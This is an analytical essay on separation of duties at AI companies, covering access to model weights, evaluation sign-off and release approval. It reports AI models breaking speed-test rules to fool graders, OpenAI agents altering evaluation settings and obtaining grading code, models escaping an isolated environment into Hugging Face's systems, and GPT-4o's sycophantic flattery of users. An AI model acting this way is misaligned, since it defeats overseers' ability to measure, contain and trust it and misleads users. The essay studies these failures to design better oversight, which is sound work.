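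Much of the trouble came from Anthropic's definition of sophisticated insiders, which was based on access to systems that process weights. Read literally, this includes a data-centre technician who can log in to one of the machines. The employee had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, could not find out why the text was broader, and promised to push for clearer wording. On the literal reading, the standard does not require protection against the technician, but on the narrower reading Anthropic needs protections that would stop a technician even if an executive helped.

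Whether a cloud provider can read the model weights on its servers is a technical question. A defender of the providers pointed out that being near a server does not let anyone read its data, and that Amazon has designed its hardware so that even its most privileged staff cannot read a customer's data. An outside security firm examined that design and found no gaps. Critics replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated such hardware, and that Anthropic had published a paper on the further protections data centres would need. Nobody could settle the matter in public without describing the defences. The critics still considered an attack unlikely, because a provider would face ruinous consequences if anyone found out.

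One way to separate duties is for the provider to hold the machines and Anthropic to hold the key that decrypts the weights, so that neither can copy them alone. But a processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, and while they are decrypted, their safety depends on the hardware. Anthropic's approvals also do not bind another company's technicians. Anthropic therefore requires partners to have equivalent controls of their own, including code review by several people, protections against insiders, and approval of access for model deployments.

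The dispute was about version 2.2 of the framework. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the framework in February 2026 and revised the new version three times by the end of May.

### Two incidents in October 2026

Two security failures at AI companies became public within two weeks of each other. Neither is known to have involved access to model weights, so they didn't directly test multi-party authorisation, but both are relevant to its limits.

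On 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the allegations. On 30 September the company found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in the room. Cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded the engineer about six times that month near the room, which the engineer was not authorized to enter. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The company had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data.

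The engineer had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025 and pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reported that prosecutors alleged "considerable support from a foreign government" and said a Saudi military official had paid for the family's flights out of the country. The defence answered that the official was a relative by marriage, and that the couple had planned to spend parental leave in Saudi Arabia and bought tickets weeks before the alleged bugging.

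If the allegations are true, the case shows how hard it is to sort insiders into classes beforehand. The engineer had studied at MIT and Berkeley, had lived in the United States for 15 years, and was a month away from a citizenship interview. Ordinary screening might well have found nothing. Under Anthropic's definitions, such a person would be a basic insider if they had no access to the weight systems, a sophisticated insider if they had the right to request it, and a state-compromised insider if a government was involved. The employer would learn whether a government was involved only after the investigation. A control that requires a second person's consent has the advantage of applying to every requester alike.

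Multi-party authorisation would not have prevented the bugging, because it controls access to files and the alleged target was conversation. Staff may discuss how a model works, or who can approve access to it, in a room that is less protected than the weights. OpenAI found the recorder within days of its installation, which may have ended the leak, but discovery could not have ended a leak of copied weights.

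The other incident involved Cathedral, a security start-up whose founders had worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. Its AI agents entered Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other suppliers' business software. Yildirim (2026) reported in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in, though Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break Anthropic's own software. The agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and said the researchers had not reached source code, weights or users' conversations.

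Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's story. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but noted that many companies have the same problem. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum.

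Nothing in these accounts indicates that Cathedral tried to cross the barrier around the weights, and a researcher who keeps access to a minimum would have had reason not to. We therefore can't conclude that the barrier held. The incident gives better evidence about what an intruder can learn before reaching it. Internal messages and personnel records could reveal who works with the weights, who approves requests, and which reasons approvers usually accept. An intruder could then write a request that looks routine and send it when the usual approver is busy. Approvers should therefore give their consent through a separate system, using their own hardware key, rather than by replying to a chat message.

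### Fitting the control to the request

Three of the five criteria clearly favor requiring several parties for access to model weights. Theft of the weights could be catastrophic if the model can help with weapons, and no one can undo it once the weights are outside the company. Theft is also hard to detect because the original stays in place and still works, so only logs and network alarms would reveal it.

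It is less clear how much conflict of interest matters when someone requests access to model weights. Nearly all requesters just want to do their work, but a rare one may intend to steal the weights and so have a strong reason to mislead the approver. The approver may have a milder conflict if they are a teammate with the same deadline, because they also lose time if the request fails. Sending requests to someone on another team therefore protects the company better.

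The main difficulty with approving access to model weights is how often people request it. If 200 engineers each request the weights twice a week and each request takes five minutes to check, approvers will spend about 33 hours a week checking. If one request in 100,000 comes from a thief, the whole company will receive one about every five years, and most approvers will never see one. They will soon approve by habit. The company could counter this by planting fake malicious requests for approvers to catch, like the mock attacks Bunn proposed for nuclear guards.

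Reducing the number of requests would help more. If tools that hide the weights can do 95% of the work, 20 requests a week remain, and an approver could review them in ten hours at half an hour each. Two people would still have to agree on what those tools may do, because a flaw in a tool would expose the weights to everyone who uses it.

The remaining requests also differ in risk. Reading part of a model on a secure machine for an hour leaves the weights where they are, so one approver from another team may be enough. Sending a full copy to a new data centre creates another place from which someone can steal it, so the company should decide more slowly and involve the security team. It should treat changes to the approval system the same way, since they affect every later request. These approvals need not delay an emergency shutdown, because the company can let an engineer stop a model without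 letting them read its weights.

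## Signing off safety evaluations

Signing off a safety evaluation depends on six duties: setting the threshold (the level of ability that counts as dangerous), designing a test for it, drawing out the model's full ability, running the test, judging the result and recording any disagreement. The team that built the model knows it best and could do all six. But that team usually wants the model to be judged safe, and it can bias the result at every stage without falsifying any numbers.

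### When the builders test their own model

People who build a model and also set its safety threshold can put the threshold just out of the model's reach, or move it later for reasons that seem good. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a change to one threshold. In one trial, experts with doctorates used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical mistakes out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 mistakes as an important warning. After more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered that figure to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of laboratory work. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, so the change did not affect the result. But users of the previous model had come within about one mistake of the old threshold, and the new one gives later models more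 room. Anthropic's reason may well be sound, but somebody with no stake in the release should have to agree to such a change, preferably before the scores come in.

Whoever designs a test decides what the company will look for, and people who build a model tend to look for failures they have seen before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways once a limited number of staff began using it. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and wrote new tests. Because the failures were new, a separate design team might have missed them too. Separating test design from model building helps more with known dangers that the builders would rather not measure.

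Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. A model may score badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or tools, and a thief or a determined user might get better results from it. One of Anthropic's tests asks the model to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 achieved at best a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic estimates that a human expert needs about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup, so changing the scaffold moved the result from less than 8 hours of expert work to more than 40.

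A team can get a low score, deliberately or by accident, by giving up too early on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. The builders should still take part in elicitation, because they know which tools suit the model. A company can have the builders and a separate team each attempt it, then use the higher score. Anthropic already does something similar with versions of a model from different points in training, and on many of its tests it reports the highest score that any version achieved.

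The people who run a test choose the settings, decide which failed attempts to repeat, and repair the grading software. Grading errors can make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that recent models had broken the rules on two versions of the speed test and that the grader had accepted their answers, which made the scores misleadingly high. Anthropic was right to stop relying on those versions. But a team hoping for a low score will search harder for errors that raised it than for errors that lowered it, so its corrections can bias the score even if each one is justified.

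The model being tested may also help run the test. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company saw no significant risk because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In July 2026 OpenAI agents altered evaluation settings and obtained grading code. This happened during wider breaches of the company's research systems, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges. A company must therefore also keep the system being tested apart from the grader.

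In practice, this means storing the grading code where the tested model can't access it and having a person approve every change. A different model can do some of the checking. According to a system card passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search 1,000 test transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read the ones it flagged. But two models from one company may miss the same problems, so this check is weaker than one by someone unconnected with either model.

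People who build a model will tend to give it the benefit of the doubt when they judge its safety evaluation results. If they also write the summary, they may play down a colleague's objection or leave it out, and executives who read only the summary will not know what the colleague said. Anyone who objects should be able to send their objection to the approvers in their own words.

### What the companies have published

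Anthropic's procedure for Opus 4.5 separated several of these duties. The Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote a report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team wrote a critique of it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received the report and the critique as separate documents, then decided whether to sign off. For Opus 4.6, three specialist teams took over the testing and the rest stayed the same.

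The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is less strict about who criticises risk reports. Internal experts draft a report, and the company seeks internal feedback on gaps and weak methods before sending it to executives for approval. The policy does not name a team that must give this feedback or require that it come from outside the drafting group. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive both the report and the feedback, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. These rules make dissent harder to suppress, but they mostly apply after the decision.

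Anthropic also only partly separates setting thresholds from judging risk assessments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds, and also decide whether a model's risk assessment is adequate. The board must approve any change after consulting the Trust, so board members would need to understand the technical effect of moving a threshold.

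In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI commits to deciding in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. It treats the result of a single elicitation attempt as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and says it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. All three practices limit the builders' discretion. But the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework does not name the team that designs or runs the tests, or anyone who must criticise the results.

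Some judgement is unavoidable, because no set of scores covers everything a model might do, and builders can train a model to do well on a fixed test. But someone making a holistic judgement can decide how much each piece of evidence counts after seeing all of it, so the choice of judge matters more than it would under a mechanical rule. Such a judgement need not favour the company. In September 2026, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

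OpenAI's procedure may soon change. The company began rewriting its safety rules in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. That would move one sign-off earlier, when stopping is cheaper.

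Other companies' published rules are less detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. Three others mentioned a similar role, and the remaining eight, including Google DeepMind, received no credit for one. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover only what the documents describe, and a company may do more than it writes down, but outsiders cannot check a separation of duties that has not been described.

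### The staff surveys on Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to show that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. By late 2025, its models scored too well on the automated tests for the tests to rule this ability out, so the company turned to its staff for a judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

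For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, most of them among its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. After each had spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work, Anthropic asked whether it could "completely automate a junior ML researcher". The company would rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None said yes, and the median estimate was twofold. However, two participants called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

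This result was clear, but the rule was lenient. Even if eight of the 18 had said yes, Anthropic would still have ruled out that the model had reached the threshold. If eight experienced users believe that a model can do a junior colleague's job, the company has good reason to think it might.

The Opus 4.6 survey had 16 participants, from a wider range of jobs, and no preset rule. Anthropic asked whether, with better tools and scaffolding, the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace one. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been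 thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, which reduced the count from 5 of 16 to 0.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised how Anthropic had obtained that figure. The company had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct only answers that overstated the risk. If three of the eleven who said "unlikely" had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but noted that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey.

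Anthropic counted one of the five as a no, although that person never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a miscount in its original review and expected the company to correct it. The accurate summary would have been fifteen noes and one missing answer. The difference is small, but a busy approver would remember "none of the participants", which sounds unanimous.

The survey's wording also favoured a "no". Staff read in the introduction that the survey was a main input to the decision on the threshold, and the crucial question was in a table of abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so eleven people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as eleven who put it at 1%. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

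METR nevertheless agreed that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that Anthropic's method might have missed a serious risk.

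Anthropic limited the damage in two ways. It published the first answers in the system card, where outsiders could see how the count had changed. It also wrote the risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, arguing that the risk of sabotage by the model was "very low but not negligible". When a company has already done much of what crossing a threshold would require, the person judging whether the model crossed it is under less pressure to say no.

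Dividing the duties would have improved the survey with little extra work. Someone outside the testing team could have written the questions and spoken to all 16 participants without knowing their first answers. Even repeating the whole exercise with different staff would take about 32 hours, at two hours per participant.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update with a less dangerous flaw, but testers had noticed something before release. The company began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

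OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, even though staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. The company launched the update because of the positive user results, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

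The user trial was less independent than it looked. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in the trial. The expert testers judged the model differently, so their unease, though vague, was more valuable than another favourable score.

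The testers could only advise. Under OpenAI's launch rules, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception were mostly used to track progress. After the failure, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It did not specify who could invoke that rule, and the testers will still only be advising if the managers who want the launch decide whether an impression is serious enough.

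OpenAI has not published how often its testers had misgivings about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge without hindsight whether their misgivings should have blocked this one. If half of all updates raise misgivings and then prove harmless, blocking on misgivings alone would hold back many good updates. The company could measure this by having testers record a verdict before they see the user results, then comparing those verdicts with what happens after launch.

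### How many parties should sign

A wrong sign-off can lead to harm as severe as the danger it misses. If a company wrongly concludes that a model cannot help with a biological weapon, it may release the model with weak safeguards, and adding stronger ones later will not undo any harm already done.

The main difference between a missed weapons ability and the GPT-4o failure is that the missed ability might be visible only to the person misusing it. Ordinary users could see GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI knew within two days that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. There is also a strong conflict of interest, because the builders want to release their model and produce most of the evidence about it. A second signatory therefore needs access to the transcripts and the means to run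 further tests.

Major models come out only a few times a year and take weeks to test, so there is time for two parties to sign off on each one. Smaller updates are more common. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, each combining many minor adjustments. For smaller updates, the two parties can agree in advance on a fixed set of tests and let one person sign when the results are clearly good. The second party should rejoin the decision if a score is borderline, a threshold changes or any tester objects.

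## Approving a model for internal use or release

After the evaluators sign off on their results, an approver decides whether the company's staff, and later its customers, may use the model. The test results alone are not enough for this decision, because the approver must also judge whether the safeguards are good enough and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly who approves a model for internal use or release and who only advises. Other companies' arrangements are harder to assess, because most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, including Google DeepMind's, do not describe an executive responsible for risk.

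### Two officers decide at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the final decision on whether a risk report is adequate and whether plans that depend on it can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of an approval only afterwards.

The report needs approval from both the chief executive and the RSO, so either should be able to block a model. This is dual control if the RSO feels free to refuse the chief executive. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

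The board and the Trust, as well as the two officers, must explicitly approve the report when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that releasing a model that could help an attacker would add little danger because a competitor's model already gives the same help. The argument may be correct, but if every company relies on it, each can justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others. Requiring their approval gives the board and the Trust a veto on a question where managers who are racing a competitor are likely to be biased.

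However, someone must first decide that the argument plays a "major role". Anthropic makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls about what the policy means, so one of the two officers can influence whether the board and the Trust get a veto over the officers' decision. Directors who read the report later might disagree, but by then the model could be in use.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only staff use, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but there is no deadline for making that determination. The next risk report must explain how Anthropic decided to let staff use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This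 is a useful check on the approvers' judgement, but it cannot stop staff from using the model in the meantime.

### One person decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the decision to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Staff first compile one report on the model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards, including how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment. Leadership then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

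Leadership can also decide without the SAG, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". This concern is sensible, since a group that could delay a release indefinitely by never finishing its review would have a veto it didn't have to justify. But OpenAI could have solved that problem without denying the group the power to refuse a release, by setting a deadline for it to approve or refuse and give its reasons.

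OpenAI also has a marginal risk rule that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are met and does not need the board's explicit approval.

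OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the body most able to stop leadership. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025 strengthened this oversight. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the committee require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release.

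The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed models at other times. Kolter said there had been no pushback. This is better evidence of the committee's influence than a written rule, since managers apparently complied even when it meant a delay. Kolter did not describe a case in which the committee refused outright to approve a model that managers wanted to release, which would have been a harder test.

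Whether the committee has a veto depends on what happens if it does nothing. If a model can't be released until the committee agrees, the committee is an approver, but if the model is released unless the committee objects, the protection depends on members learning about a problem in time. Kolter mentioned a "final review", which suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published how it defines the "safety and security" issues over which the committee has power. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Without staff, the members would depend on the managers they oversee for most of their information.

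The work of preparing that information may also have changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the model | Internal experts | Staff who compile reports on abilities and safeguards |
| Advises | Internal reviewers and, usually, outside experts | SAG |
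| Decides | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or the chief executive's designee |
| Receives information | Board and Trust, after the decision | SSC |
| Can block or reverse the decision | Board and Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | SSC and board |
| Decides whether the rules apply | RSO, who interprets the policy | SAG, when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model |

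In November 2026 OpenAI added more checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The SAG may examine these decisions, and the SSC oversees them. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or postpone release. The reviews create more opportunities to block a model, but reviewers have a veto only if leadership cannot overrule them.

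### Internal use

Internal use exposes fewer people to a model than a release does, but it often gives the model more access. Once a model leaves OpenAI's isolated research environment for internal deployment, it can reach the internet and the company's chat system, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk.

Anthropic also warns that a model that staff use widely could manipulate how the company trains and deploys later models, and could distort the evidence about their safety. Approving an unsafe model for internal use can therefore weaken all later approvals, because the people making them would be relying on evidence that the model had helped to corrupt.

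Before a model leaves the isolated environment, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays past sessions of Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved in real work. OpenAI installs the same classifiers against biological and cyber misuse that it uses for the public, and monitors everything the model does. By default, staff who use Codex must run a tool that checks for risky actions and sends them back to the user.

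These tests cannot find every problem, as OpenAI learned from its model for long tasks. Some failures appear only in use, so banning all internal use until testing ends would remove one of the company's best tests. The approver should instead allow a particular use, such as 20 named people using the model for two weeks without access to the security systems. Giving the model to a thousand people, or letting it change production code, should need another approval.

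Even a review before internal deployment would start too late for some models. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved, a research model, so a review before release would never have considered it. Staff were still testing it, so a review before internal deployment would have come too late. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A company therefore needs someone to approve the conditions under which it trains and tests a dangerous model, as well as who may use the model afterwards.

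To strengthen decisions about internal use, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, suggested in 2025 that companies create an internal deployment team and a separate board to oversee it. The separation matters because almost everyone who works on a model expects to benefit from using it. A team that wants faster research should not be the only judge of whether the model is safe enough to help with research. The board would need the power to refuse internal use, because a board that only received reports would provide oversight without separation of duties.

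The other proposal, from *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), is a compulsory wait before internal use. A developer would file a hash of each new version of a model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the developer could not test one version and use another. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version for one specific incident.

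A compulsory wait is easy to check and protects testers from pressure to finish early. It does not improve the tests, so a company could run poor ones for ten days and then proceed. It would also slow safety research that needs the newest model. A wait is therefore more useful alongside an approver who can refuse than as a replacement for one.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Two public disputes show how an approval procedure can fail or nearly fail. Both involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft set up to review models. Microsoft described the board in a 2023 response to the British government. The two companies had set up the review process in 2021, before any law required one, and had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later deployment in other products.

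In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The investigation, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the two companies' joint board.

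In principle, this was a stronger arrangement than two approvers inside one company. Microsoft and OpenAI had different managers and partly different interests, so one might notice a danger that the other preferred to ignore. OpenAI apparently did object. The companies had agreed to get the joint board's approval, but the software did not require it, and Microsoft could already run GPT-4 in its own search engine. The arrangement therefore lacked what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. The companies could have set up their servers to run a new model for the public only after both had signed an approval for that use.

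Microsoft's 2023 document lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the review process. Both this and The New Yorker's account can be true if the board reviewed the model after the Indian test or for a different deployment. Outsiders therefore learn little from a company's statement that a board reviewed a model unless they know when the review took place and which uses it covered.

The test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The article covers the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. Even if she is right, OpenAI's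 partner may still be able to ignore its review process.

### Murati's testimony about a claimed exemption

In May 2026, the jury in the same trial watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

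Murati testified that she then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. Kwon's account did not match Altman's, so she made sure the model went through the board anyway.

Altman's answers in court were more general. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer said in closing that there was no evidence Musk had placed restrictions on his donations. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable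 mission, so neither verdict would have established what Altman told Murati.

Murati's account deserves considerable weight because she testified under oath about a conversation she took part in, and she described checking the claim with the person best placed to know. But she now runs a competing AI company, and Musk's lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes. Altman may also have misunderstood something a lawyer said, in which case his statement was wrong but not a lie.

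A chief executive who misremembers legal advice can exempt a dangerous model as easily as one who invents it, so the company needs the same protection in either case. The review took place because Murati was senior enough to question the claim and knew whom to ask. A junior engineer who heard the same thing from the chief executive might have released the model. If the board had required a written exemption directly from the legal team, nobody would have had to rely on Altman to remember the advice correctly or on Murati to question his account.

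OpenAI's 2025 framework would handle part of this problem better. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision, though on most questions it only advises. But someone first has to notice that the answer is unclear and ask the group. Staff may not think to ask if the chief executive announces that the lawyers have already settled the matter.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

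A company can also exempt a model from part of a procedure by reading its own rules narrowly. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, raised questions about whether the company was following its framework, and that some critics claimed the release broke California's AI safety laws.

The framework's rules on hacking ability show how such a dispute can arise. A model reaches the "High" cybersecurity threshold if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Before using such a model internally on a large scale, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, here meaning the danger that the model causes harm on its own initiative. OpenAI also describes the risk partly as hacking ability combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

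The requirement can be read strictly, so that hacking ability alone triggers it, or narrowly, so that it applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, because the safeguards address the combination of the two. The strict reading fits the text better, because the requirement doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response for a model that reaches "High" in any category. But that list is headed "Potential response", so the narrow reading can't be ruled out.

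The SAG's power to settle unclear cases would help less here, because it only covers whether the framework applies to a model. The group recommends safeguards for covered models, but leadership decides which ones are needed. The person who wants to release a model could therefore also choose the interpretation of the requirements that permits it. OpenAI could avoid this by having two parties agree on what each requirement means before any decision about a model depends on it.

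### Deciding that a review does not apply

Even a good review offers little protection if one person can decide that a model does not need it. Suppose that two approvers together miss 11% of seriously flawed models, as in the earlier example where half of each approver's misses have a common cause. Suppose also that one manager wrongly exempts 10% of flawed models from review. All of those get through, along with 11% of the rest:

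0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.199

Because of the manager's exemptions, about 20% of flawed models now get through, the same share as if a single approver had reviewed every model.

Requiring two people to agree to each exemption reduces the share of flawed models that they exempt from 10% to about 5%, if half of their wrong exemptions also have a common cause. The share of flawed models that gets through then falls to about 16%. The 10% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that a company should protect the decision to skip a review almost as carefully as the review itself.

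Only some of the problems with approval procedures at AI companies come from someone wrongly declaring that the procedures do not apply. Murati's testimony is the closest match, though the review went ahead in that case. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also fits if the critics were right. In India, Microsoft reportedly proceeded without clearance, but it is not clear that anyone declared the test exempt. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not reached the point where a release review would apply. OpenAI put the sycophantic update to GPT-4o through its launch process but made the wrong decision at the end.

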